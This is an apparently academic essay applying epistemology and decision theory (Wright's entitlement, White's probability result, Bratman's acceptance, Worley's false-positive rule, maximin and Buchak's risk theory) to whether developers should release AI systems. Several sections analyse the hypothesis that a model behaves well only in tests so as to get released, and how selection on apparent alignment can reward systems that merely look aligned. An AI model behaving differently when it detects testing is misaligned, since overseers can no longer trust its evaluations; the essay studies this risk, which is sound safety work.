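Even if dominance arguments worked, they might supply the wrong kind of reason. A practical reason for adopting an attitude is that having it would be useful or pleasant. An epistemic reason is connected with truth or knowledge, as evidence is. Jenkins points out that if someone offers you chocolate for adopting an attitude, adopting it may be practically rational without being epistemically rational. Sceptics deny that we have good epistemic reason to trust our senses, not that trusting them is useful. Jenkins and Pritchard both worry that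 Wright has answered only the practical question.

Wright's argument is usually compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they gain eternal happiness if God exists and lose little otherwise. Wright accepts that the two have the same structure, since both appeal to what a person wants. But he thinks the type of reason depends on the type of goal. The goal of trusting induction is to have true and useful beliefs, rather than happiness, so the reason for trusting it is both practical and epistemic.

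Jenkins finds one version of this reply too permissive, because it could make accepting a falsehood epistemically rational if doing so led a person to many unrelated truths. Jenkins suggests that whether it is rational to accept a proposition should depend on what a person gains or loses with regard to that proposition itself.

Wright illustrates the same difficulty with an invented case. A demon offers to teach him powerful new methods in mathematics if he can bring himself to believe Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote. The reward is entirely knowledge, but Wright agrees that something would be wrong with the belief. He therefore adds that a real entitlement must not compromise any legitimate standard of inquiry. Trust in the conjecture would fail this requirement, because mathematicians can do mathematics without it and should wait for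 a proof. He argues that trust in some starting points meets the requirement, because no inquiry could begin without it. He compares regretting that inquiry depends on such trust with regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue.

That argument defends trusting some things without evidence, but it gives no way to decide which ones. Wright admits he has no general way to separate real entitlements from prejudices and mere assumptions, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge left for his theory.

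AI developers receive offers much like the demon's. Releasing a system might teach a developer a great deal about how such systems behave in the world, and earn it money. The money is a practical reason for release and the knowledge is partly an epistemic one, but neither makes it more likely that the system is safe. The developer can count both as benefits of release, but not as support for the transfer assumption.

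### How risk passes from the assumption to the conclusion

Wright himself asked why, if someone is entitled to trust a background condition without evidence, the conclusions that rest on it are not equally uncertain. He called this problem leaching and compared it to rising damp, which spreads from a building's foundations into its walls.

His original answer was that the risk affects only what people can claim. If there is a material world and your eyes work, you may well know that there is a hand in front of you, but you are trusting, without evidence, that you are in a position to know it. By the same reasoning, a developer whose tests are a good guide might know that its system is safe without being able to show that it knows. That would not help the public much, since the public has to rely on what the developer can show.

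Moretti argues that the risk also affects the conclusion, using a result the philosopher Roger White proved in 2006. White's proof applies to AI tests. Let E be the evidence that the system passed every test, and let G be the claim that it will behave well after release. Let D be the hypothesis that the system behaves well only in tests and will misbehave later. Pr(D) is the probability of D before testing, and Pr(D | E) is its probability after the developer sees the results.

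If D is true, the system is certain to pass, so by the usual rule for updating probabilities

Pr(D | E) = Pr(D) / Pr(E).

As long as D was possible and the developer was not already certain of a clean record, Pr(E) is less than 1 and Pr(D | E) is greater than Pr(D). The clean record has made D more likely. G and D cannot both be true, so

Pr(G | E) ≤ 1 − Pr(D | E) < 1 − Pr(D).

After the tests, then, the developer's confidence that the system will behave well must be lower than its confidence before the tests that D was false. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens:

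| Hypothesis | Probability before testing | Chance of a clean record | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system behaves well everywhere | 45% | 100% | 90% |
| It misbehaves openly | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| It behaves well only in tests (D) | 5% | 100% | 10% |

The tests were useful because they raised the probability that the system behaves well everywhere from 45% to 90%. But they did so only by ruling out open misbehaviour, which also raised the probability of D from 5% to 10%. If a 5% risk of D was already too high for the developer to accept, a 10% risk is too high as well.

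The proof works only for a hypothesis that predicts the evidence. "Tests are a poor guide" is too vague to predict that the system will pass. One hypothesis that does predict this is that the system behaves well in order to get released and can always tell when it is in a test. This is the possibility that worries developers most.

Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, offer defenders of entitlement two possible replies. The first is to treat the background condition as certain, which sets the probability of the sceptical hypothesis to zero and blocks the first step of the proof. They argue that if people really have a warrant to treat something as certain, a measure of their risk should take account of that warrant as well as their evidence. The second is to leave the hypothesis out of the calculation, so that it has no probability at all. People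 can ignore a possibility in this sense even if they are aware of it. The physicists who detected gravitational waves did not consider whether the Matrix had fabricated their data, though some had probably seen the film. Moretti and Wright find the second reply more promising but do not commit themselves to it.

Neither answer suits the release decision, though both may suit scepticism about the material world. Nobody has found evidence of the Matrix, whereas developers have found models that recognise tests and behave differently as a result. Setting the probability of D to zero would be worse than ignoring D for a while, because the rule for updating multiplies the old probability, so no later evidence could raise it above zero.

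Unlike someone worried about the Matrix, a developer can find a different kind of evidence against D. Suppose a study of the system's internal workings lowered the probability of D from 5% to 1% before testing and moved the other four percentage points to the hypothesis that the system behaves well everywhere. After the same clean record, the probability of D would then be 2% instead of 10%.

### Accepting something only for a particular purpose

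The developer still has to decide what to do about any remaining doubt. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes an attitude, acceptance, that suits this position better than Wright's trust because it is compatible with doubt. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another, even when it is relevant to both. Belief does not change with the context in this way.

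Bratman compares a chair with a two-storey ladder. He thinks each is very likely to be in good condition, and he would bet on either at the same odds. When he considers using them, he takes the chair's condition for granted but not the ladder's. He has equally good reason to believe that each is sound, but a mistake about the ladder could injure him much more seriously.

In another of his cases, someone planning building work wants to know whether they can afford to do it all at once. Each contractor has given a range of possible costs. To be careful, the planner assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range, but would bet on a lower total. If there are five contractors, each with an independent 10% chance of charging the maximum, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. The planner's figure is sensible for a budget, even though the actual total will almost certainly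 be lower.

Some psychologists hold that how much evidence people need before they believe something depends on the consequences of being wrong. Lynch argues in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* that this theory probably describes acceptance rather than belief. Bratman's ladder example supports that view, since the danger of falling changes what the climber takes for granted without changing the odds at which he would bet that the ladder is sound.

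A developer can therefore put the probability that its system will behave well at 90% and still treat the system as untrustworthy when deciding what it may do. The developer is not contradicting itself or pretending, because the assumption does guide what it does. People can also choose what to accept in a way that they cannot choose what to believe, so Worley's advice about choosing hinges makes the most sense as advice about acceptance.

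Accepting that a system is unsafe requires more than taking precautions. Wright discusses an airline passenger who takes free accident insurance, which would help their family if the plane crashed. The passenger is not assuming that the plane will crash, or they would refuse to board. Similarly, a developer that buys better monitoring and then releases the system in a setting where nobody could undo a failure has only insured itself against the system being unsafe. If it had planned as if the system were unsafe, it would have held the system back.

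The developer should not report a planning assumption as a finding. If it thinks a system is probably safe but tells a regulator that the system is unsafe, it has misstated its evidence, even if it did so out of caution. The regulator might then add its own safety margin without realising that the developer's assessment already includes one, or wrongly conclude that a rival's system is safer. The developer should report its estimate and the evidence for it, and state its planning assumptions separately.

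The same rule applies, with more at stake, to a developer that has no fallback and releases its system on the assumption that the system's good behaviour in tests will continue after release. The developer may have had to accept that assumption to act, but it can't tell the public that its tests have shown the system to be safe.

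## Should one adopt the assumption least likely to cause false confidence in safety?

When developers have to choose among assumptions they cannot establish, Worley suggests asking what would happen if each were false, and adopting the one least likely to leave people trusting an unsafe system.

### How the argument works

Worley claims that the outcomes of AGI cluster around total success and catastrophe, so wrongly trusting an alignment scheme does far more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Researchers could make fewer errors of both kinds, but Worley thinks this depends largely on how error-prone individual researchers are. It is easier to make one error less often by making the other more often. Researchers who try only the schemes that look very likely to work will reject some good ones but trust fewer bad ones.

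Researchers can also rely on fewer assumptions. If a scheme needs five independent assumptions to hold, each with a 90% chance, it has a 59% chance of working (0.9⁵). With two, it would have an 81% chance. But Worley argues that nobody can eliminate every assumption, because people cannot always find a complete proof in a reasonable time and would face the problem of the criterion even with unlimited time.

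Worley thinks nobody can adequately assess how likely the remaining assumptions are to be true, so people have to choose them using "criteria other than likelihood of being true". Worley proposes that, all else being equal, designers should choose the assumption with the lowest risk of false positives.

For the transfer assumption, the rule favours assuming that good behaviour in tests will not carry over, because a developer that assumes this never releases an untrustworthy system by mistake. But the same reasoning would favour assuming that every alignment scheme will fail, since someone who trusts no scheme has no false positives. The rule depends on the phrase "all else being equal" to avoid this conclusion, and Worley does not say how much extra risk a better chance of success is worth.

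### Moral facts

Worley first applies the rule to the question of whether moral facts exist. An AI system needs norms to resolve conflicts between people's values and, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, to infer those values from what people do. Moral realists hold that moral facts exist, anti-realists that they do not, and sceptics that we do not know.

The paper compares the three positions using an example about two people and dessert. Alice prefers cake to pie and wants to be the only one who eats cake. Bob prefers pie to cake and wants to be the only one who eats pie. An AI system could easily satisfy them both. But suppose there are no moral facts, and the system wrongly assumes that the Golden Rule (do to others as you would have them do to you) is one. Alice does not want others to eat cake, so the system infers that she does not really want cake either, and it reasons the same way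 about Bob and pie. Neither gets what they wanted, and both are worse off than if the system had followed their preferences.

Now suppose that the Golden Rule is a moral fact, but the designers assumed there are no moral facts. The system adopts any value that everyone shares, and Alice and Bob both value fairness. One day Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. The system could fairly let both eat or let neither eat. In Worley's example, letting neither eat happens to follow the Golden Rule, while letting both eat breaks it. So the system sometimes goes wrong, but it gets some things right by accident because the moral fact has already influenced what Alice and Bob care about.

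A sceptical system would also start with fairness, but it would keep looking for moral facts. If the Golden Rule is a moral fact, the system might discover this and change its behaviour. If there are no moral facts, it would keep fairness as a provisional norm and would not overrule anyone on the basis of a supposed moral fact. Worley concludes that realism carries the highest risk of false positives and scepticism the lowest, and recommends that researchers assume scepticism and design AI systems to do the same.

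The example is unfair to realism because the harm in it comes from overconfidence about the Golden Rule. The realist system assumes that there are moral facts, but it is also certain of a particular moral claim, which is false. A realist system that was unsure which moral claims were true would hesitate to take away Alice's cake, much as the sceptical system would.

Worley also judges success by whether people get what they want, and says that AI systems need not follow moral facts that contradict human preferences. By that standard, missing a moral fact rarely does much harm. But a moral realist might think that factory farming is terribly wrong whatever most people prefer. That realist would consider a powerful system that efficiently served those preferences a catastrophe, and calling it aligned a false positive. So how bad each error is depends partly on the moral question that Worley's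 rule was supposed to let designers leave open.

Does the rule really avoid likelihoods? Let p be the probability that moral facts exist. Then, for any assumption the designers adopt,

risk of a false positive = p × (risk if moral facts exist) + (1 − p) × (risk if they do not).

With invented numbers, Worley's ranking might look like this:

| Designers assume | Risk if moral facts exist | Risk if they do not |
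|---|---|---|
| Realism | 5% | 60% |
| Anti-realism | 20% | 5% |
| Scepticism | 5% | 5% |

Choosing between realism and anti-realism requires an estimate of p. On these numbers, anyone more than about 79% sure that there are moral facts should assume realism. Some philosophers may well be that sure. About 62% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, though people can lean towards a view with much less than 79% confidence. But designers can choose scepticism without estimating p, because it does at least as well as both rivals in each column. This is the best case for Worley's claim that they do not need to know how likely each position is to be true.

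But that depends on the sceptical system not being misled. Worley says it could become confident in realism and act on that belief. If there are no moral facts, it would then make the same mistake as the realist system. The problem of the criterion gives some reason to expect this, since on Worley's account nobody can reliably tell whether moral facts exist. If this possibility raised scepticism's risk in the right-hand column from 5% to 15%, anti-realism would be safer for anyone who thought moral facts less than 40% likely, so the designers would need to estimate p after all.

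Scepticism also looks like declining to choose. Worley argued that designers must take some position on moral facts, but they need not if a system can work while leaving the question open. The system does need a way to settle conflicts. In the dessert example, Worley instructs it to adopt any value that everyone shares, but does not test that instruction for false positives. Even if two people both value fairness, eight billion people may share no value precise enough to settle a dispute.

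Worley's recommendation changed when the list of options changed. *RFC*, an earlier draft of this part of the paper, considered only two assumptions, that moral facts exist and that they do not, and recommended the second. A reader of the draft raised a puzzle about a system whose values include never treating anything as a moral fact. If the system can never give up that rule, it is treating the rule itself as a moral fact, and if it can give the rule up, the designers may lose the principle they wanted it to keep. Worley's reply, which is already close to scepticism, was that designers should avoid schemes that depend on moral facts but need not stop the system from coming to believe in them.

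### Machine minds and Goodhart's curse

Worley then asks whether designers should assume that an AGI will have a mind. If it has none, they can influence it only by changing its algorithms or shaping its behaviour. If it is conscious, Worley thinks they can also use "philosophical" methods, which engage with how it forms beliefs, what it thinks exists and what it values.

Worley recommends assuming that the machine is conscious, because optimising a measure tends to make it diverge from what it is supposed to measure, a problem Yudkowsky named Goodhart's curse. Worley recommends this even though assuming a mindless machine at first looks safer. Methods that work on algorithms and behaviour should keep working if the machine turns out to have a mind, because they never depended on its lacking one, while philosophical methods would probably fail on a machine that has no mind for them to address.

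The curse combines two effects. The first is economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Hanoi under French rule, for example, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The second is the optimiser's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimated value usually turns out worse than its estimate, because people are especially likely to pick options they have overestimated.

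A small model shows how this works. Suppose developers score each candidate system for how aligned it appears, and

score = true alignment + error.

Suppose true alignment and error vary independently across candidates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Error then accounts for half the variation in scores, so a system's true alignment is on average half its score. If the developers pick the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, its score will average about 3.5 and its true alignment about 1.8. If they pick from 10,000, the averages will be about 5.4 and 2.7. The average gap between score and true alignment therefore grows as they choose from more candidates.

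Worley argues that both main ways of aligning a mindless machine have this problem. People who adjust a system's algorithm keep the changes that make it look most aligned to them. A system that infers human values from behaviour keeps the best-fitting model of them, which may be wrong. Worley concludes that such methods will "reliably result in AGI that diverge from human values", and that designers must therefore accept the greater risk of assuming the machine is conscious.

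That conclusion is too strong. In the model above, selection widened the gap between score and truth, but it also produced better systems. The highest-scoring of 100 systems had a true alignment of 1.8, compared with 0 for a system picked at random. To conclude that selection ends in failure, Worley needs a further premise, perhaps that even a small shortfall is fatal, or that very large errors are much more common than very large true values. In the second case, strong selection would mostly pick systems with large errors, and the winner might be hardly better than a random choice. Worley mentions other forms of the problem but sets them aside and relies on the kind of gap in the model.

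*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* asks people who claim that optimising a wrong goal hard enough would cause human extinction to be more exact. They might mean that every slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation. Or they might make the much stronger claim that a single amount would be dangerous for every wrong goal. It also asks them to say how much optimisation they have in mind and how wrong the goal has to be. The related paper by Kovarik (2024) takes no position on whether the extinction claim is true. It identifies conditions that a model would have to meet to be informative about arguments for that claim, and suggests that meeting them all might make a formal evaluation "exceedingly difficult".

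Philosophical methods may not escape the curse either. Suppose designers try several ways of explaining human values to a conscious machine and keep the one that seems to persuade it best. They still have to judge its sincerity from what it says, what it does or what they can read of its internal states. They are therefore selecting for apparent persuasion, much as a school that judges teachers by exam results may select for teaching to the test. A defender of Worley could reply that a machine that really understood and shared the aim would correct for faulty measures on its own. But the designers would still need a way to tell that machine from one that had merely learned what to say.

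The more surprising problem is that Worley's count of false positives is incomplete. Worley argues that assuming the machine has no mind leads to fewer false positives, and rejects this choice only because it is so unlikely to succeed. But if optimising behaviour produces systems that look aligned and are not, trusting them is also a false positive. Worley's first analysis left out these errors because it counted only those that arise when designers are wrong about whether the machine has a mind. If they are included, Worley's rule might favour philosophical methods without any exception.

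Which assumption is least likely to cause false confidence depends on how likely the machine is to have a mind. Worley says that the risk of assuming a mind is "proportionate with the likelihood that we do not build conscious AGI". Suppose that behavioural methods lead to false confidence 80% of the time, whether or not the machine has a mind, and that philosophical methods do so 20% of the time if it has a mind and always if it does not. Philosophical methods would then be safer only if the chance of a mind were above 25%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Designers could instead leave the question open, as Worley recommends for moral facts, but the paper does not consider this option for machine minds.

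If designers accept more risk of false positives for a better chance of success, as the paper says, the recommendation also depends on whether they can withhold their systems. Worley assumes that someone will eventually build AGI, in which case a method that almost never works offers little protection, even if it rarely misleads anyone. A developer that could withhold its system would have less reason to accept the greater risk of false positives. And if there will be no other chance to align AGI, rejecting the only scheme that would have worked is a larger loss than the argument first assumed.

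### Do developers have to decide whether the machine has a mind?

AI companies now use methods that look philosophical in Worley's sense. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists constitutional AI and deliberative alignment among the methods that alignment research has focused on. In constitutional AI, a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed, a model learns the text of safety rules and practises reasoning about them before answering.

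In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it wrote mainly for the models themselves. The company generally prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate good judgement, but also sets a few absolute limits. In the constitution, Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and does not claim to know whether Claude is conscious. So it addresses Claude's values and beliefs without making either of the assumptions Worley offered.

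This is possible because Worley uses "mind" to mean both having subjective experience and being open to influence through reasons and ideas, and a system could have one without the other. A language model learns from text, so an explanation can change its behaviour whether or not the model has subjective experience. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that how people write about AI can affect how aligned a model is, if that writing is in the text the model first learns from. Later training dampened the effect but did not remove it. This shows that methods of this kind can affect a system without its designers first deciding whether it is conscious, though it doesn't settle whether a conscious machine would respond better to reasons.

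The constitution is closer to Worley's advice on moral facts. Anthropic uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, without deciding what, if anything, makes moral claims true. It asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to approach them with the same rigour and humility as unsettled empirical ones. This is roughly moral scepticism, though Anthropic also gives Claude much practical moral guidance.

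Anthropic's approach is subject to Goodhart's curse. Claude uses the constitution to help produce its own training material, including responses that fit the document and rankings of possible responses. Training on those rankings optimises a measure of agreement with the constitution, and a model could score well just by learning what ranks highly. Anthropic partly allows for this by asking Claude, during the current period of AI development, to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical judgement. It does so because training may have left Claude with bad values that nobody has noticed. But Claude also learns that priority through imperfect training.

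### The two-cluster premise

The argument depends on the claim that outcomes cluster at the two extremes, which Worley takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). This is a claim about how likely different outcomes are, and nobody can check it against past cases of AGI because there are none.

The premise strongly affects how much caution the rule justifies. In the release table, a false positive loses 10,000 units and a false negative loses 60, a ratio of about 167 to 1. Suppose instead that only one false positive in a hundred lost 10,000 units, and the rest were recoverable failures that lost 50 each. The average loss from a false positive would then be about 150, only two and a half times the loss from a false negative. Designers would still have reason to worry more about false positives, but they would accept many more of them for a better chance of success.

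Defending the two-cluster premise as the safest one to assume would be circular. The premise would probably reduce false positives by making designers more cautious, but Worley's reason for minimising false positives is that outcomes fall into two clusters. A weaker premise would be better. The rule of minimising false positives needs only a serious chance of a catastrophe much worse than the loss from delay, even if many outcomes are moderate.

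### From false positives to usefulness

Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* came out in print in May 2026, according to *Uncertain Updates May 2026*. In it, Worley still holds that people must make assumptions they cannot justify, but says they choose the ones that lead them to believe claims that help them achieve their goals. Worley infers that the truth people can know depends partly on what they care about. The 2019 rule is a special case of this broader account, since the most useful assumption for someone who cares above all about avoiding catastrophe may well be the one least likely to cause false confidence.

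Stanislav Krym accepts that people have to make pragmatic assumptions, but argues in *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction* that evidence usually overwhelms them. In Krym's example, one person is 90% sure that a coin is fair, and another is 90% sure that it lands heads three times in four. If they flip it 100 times and get 75 heads, the result favours the biased coin by about 480,000 to 1. The first person should now think there is only about a 0.002% chance that the coin is fair, so the two people almost completely agree. However, Krym doubts that this explains moral disagreements, and thinks they probably come from incompatible values.

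TAG makes the opposite point in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, that real people may have too little evidence to agree and may never have thought of the right hypothesis. Both points seem correct, but they apply to different assumptions. Evidence about how models behave in ordinary use is plentiful, so developers' starting assumptions about it should not matter for long. We have no similar supply of repeated observations for moral facts, or for irreversible situations that no comparable system has faced.

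In *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*, Worley wrote that Krym's review had not changed Worley's mind about anything. The top prize went to *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental*, which led Worley to concede that fundamental uncertainty rarely affects decisions.

For an AI developer, usefulness is a worse guide than the 2019 rule, which at least makes the developer ask what would happen if its assumption were false. A company that wants to release its model will find it very useful to assume that the model is safe. TAG warns against thinking that belief can make something true, and Worley's account does not require that mistake. A company's priorities can give it a reason to investigate a question or to plan around one answer, but the model's behaviour after release does not depend on which answer the company preferred.

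## How do decision rules treat an unknown probability of catastrophe?

Worley asks which assumption a developer should adopt. Decision theorists usually ask instead which act the developer should choose, given the payoffs and whatever anyone knows about the probabilities. They have several rules for this. With the payoffs in the release table, nearly all the rules favour holding back, but for different reasons, and some favour release if the numbers change a little.

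### The break-even probability

An act's expected value is the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. Let p be the probability that the transfer assumption is true. Releasing the system then has an expected value of 100p − 10,000(1 − p), and holding it back has an expected value of 40p. Release is better when

60p > 10,000(1 − p).

The 60 is G, the amount that release gains over holding back if the assumption is true. The 10,000 is L, the amount that release loses if the assumption is false. For any G and L, release has the higher expected value when

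p > L / (L + G).

Here the break-even probability that the assumption is true is 10,000/10,060, or about 99.4%. So a developer that goes by expected value should release only if it puts the chance that the assumption is false below about 0.6%, or 1 in 168.

A developer that cannot put a number on p can still use the formula, because the developer only has to judge whether p is above 99.4%. Someone who thinks p is between 70% and 95% can hold the system back without refining the estimate. The rule also takes both kinds of error into account and lets good evidence change the decision.

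It works less well when p is close to the break-even point. At p = 99%, releasing has an expected value of −1 and holding back 39.6. At p = 99.9%, the figures are about 90 and 40. Hardly anyone can tell a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance in an unprecedented case. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 500 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 168 end in one, and no such record exists. The break-even point also depends on the payoffs, which are guesses too. It would be 94.3% if L were 1,000 and 99.994% if L were a million.

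*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it does not make the estimate accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

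Expected value also has trouble with enormous losses. If L were 60 trillion, the developer would have to hold back the release because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, so anyone could block any release by describing a bad enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI as things stand, but it doesn't settle how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it.

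### Rules that use no probabilities

A person who cannot estimate p at all might use a rule that does not need it.

Maximin says to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best payoff available in the same state, calls the difference "regret", and says to choose the act with the smallest maximum regret. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act as

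w × best payoff + (1 − w) × worst payoff,

where w is an optimism weight between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Release | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −10,000 | 0 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 10,000 | 60 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz with w = 0.5 | −4,950 | 20 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz with w = 0.999 | 89.9 | 39.96 | Release |

Maximin requires people only to rank the outcomes. Two people who disagree about whether to value the disaster at −10,000 or −10 million will make the same choice under it. But maximin ignores how much better the other outcomes are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the 15 is 99% likely. A developer using maximin would likewise refuse to release a system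 that might gain a billion units because it might lose one unit.

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. Suppose the failure were recoverable and caused a loss of 50 units instead of 10,000. Maximin would still favour holding back. Minimax regret would favour release, because the largest regret would be 50 for release and 60 for holding back.

It is not obvious whether maximin or minimax regret is the more cautious rule. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would certainly harm land animals that drink from it. Experts disagree about whether the lake will recover only with the chemical, recover without it, or die either way. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome of adding the chemical is then −17, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing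 is the maximin choice. But doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, for letting the lake die when the chemical would have saved it, while adding the chemical has a maximum regret of 5, so adding it is the minimax regret choice. Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the precautionary choice, but someone trying to protect the lake might well disagree.

Minimax regret has a stranger flaw. Adding an option that nobody would take can change the choice. In the recoverable failure example, minimax regret favoured release. Suppose the developer could also hold the system back and bet that it is untrustworthy, for a payoff of −200 if the transfer assumption is true and 60 if it is false. The best payoff when the assumption is false is now 60, so the maximum regret of release rises to 110. Holding back without betting still has a maximum regret of 60, and the bet has 300. Minimax regret now favours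 holding the system back without betting, although the two original options have the same payoffs as before.

Hurwicz's rule favours release only if w is above 0.994. This threshold comes from the break-even formula with w in place of p, because both acts turn out best when the transfer assumption is true. But w describes a general attitude of optimism, so evidence such as good test results can be a reason to raise p but not w. Two developers with the same evidence and payoffs could therefore make opposite choices, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

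### When is maximin a reasonable precaution?

Since maximin is unreasonable in general, its defenders try to say when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted an answer from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004), he restricts the precautionary principle to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, care little for the potential gains, and face unacceptable outcomes. By 2006 he had added that the outcomes must be realistic. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

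The release decision meets most of these conditions, but it may not meet the one about gains. Nobody has a reliable probability for the transfer assumption, and an irreversible disaster is clearly unacceptable. The threat is also realistic, since developers have already found models that behave differently when they recognise a test. But Anthropic described its delays as costly, so its investors presumably care about the 60 units, while people who would share in a disaster but not in the profits may care much less. Gardiner's case for precaution on climate relied on an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. There is no agreed figure for holding back an AI system, and the cost will differ from system to system.

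The condition about realism also brings back a rough judgement about probability, because people have to decide whether a threat is more than barely possible. Gardiner's principle is therefore best suited to cases where people know that a catastrophe is a realistic possibility but can say little more than that.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that Rawls's conditions describe a thought experiment. Rawls could stipulate a single decision-maker with two well-defined options, one of which had an acceptable worst outcome. Climate policy has many decision-makers, nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like, and climate measures may carry serious risks of their own. A company choosing whether to release one model is closer to Rawls's case, because it has a definite decision to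 make. But whether the worst outcome of holding back is acceptable depends on what other developers do, which the company does not control.

*There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single decision rule captures precaution, and offers a few practices from navigation as better examples. The legal scholar Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly where precaution is very expensive. He notes that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has come to endorse it for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards.

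### A range of probabilities

People who cannot give an exact probability often know enough to give a range. Suppose the developer can say only that the probability that the transfer assumption is true lies between 0.9 and 0.999.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of release | −910 | 89.9 |
| Expected value of holding back | 36 | 39.96 |

One rule for imprecise probabilities is to choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Here it favours holding back, because the lowest expected value is 36 for holding back and −910 for release. At the upper end of the range, expected value favours release, so the evidence alone does not settle the choice. Unlike maximin, this rule lets evidence change the choice, and the developer could release if further research raised the lower end of the range above 99.4%.

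Farber thinks this caution about a range is more reasonable outside the laboratory than in a well-known experiment with two urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can justify both preferences, because if the second urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red, it must have more than a 50% chance of giving blue. Outside the laboratory, when experts have two models of a situation with completely different implications, they probably do not understand the situation. The truth may lie outside both models, just as an urn that was supposed to contain only red and blue balls might turn out to contain green ones.

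Farber prefers α-maxmin, which applies a version of Hurwicz's rule to the ends of the range by taking a weighted average of an act's best and worst expected values. For the range above, the developer would need to put about 95% of the weight on the best value for the rule to favor release. Farber likes this method because it is simple and open. Officials have to state the best and worst plausible cases and how optimistic they are being, and the public can argue with their answers. That openness is valuable, but the weight is as arbitrary as w was. The ends of the range also need justification, because a developer that wanted to release could report a range of 0.995 to 0.999.

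A person can also give extra weight to bad outcomes while knowing the probabilities exactly. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude, risk-avoidance, from ambiguity-aversion, which is caution about probabilities that people cannot state sharply. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sets out a theory of risk-avoidance. For an act with two outcomes, it gives

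value = worst payoff + r(p) × (best payoff − worst payoff),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. One of Buchak's examples of a risk-avoidant attitude is r(p) = p². A developer with that attitude should release only if p² is above 99.4%, which means that p must be above about 99.7%. Its attitude has halved the chance of failure it can accept, from 0.6% to 0.3%.

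Buchak thinks that people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are with their own lives, but that someone deciding for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should take only the risks that every reasonable person would take. This seems a better argument for caution about AI than maximin provides. A developer that releases a powerful system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. Under Buchak's rule, the developer would still have to weigh what would be lost by holding back. But the rule requires a probability, so a developer that has none cannot use it.

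### Who decides when the evidence is enough?

A developer's safety team has to report something to the people who decide about release. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot do this without considering the consequences of a mistake, because no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, and a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had required for the hypothesis that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

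Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's modern version of Rudner's view, that scientists should weigh the consequences of error "and set burdens of proof accordingly". The break-even formula is a simple way to do this, since the confidence the developer needs rises with L.

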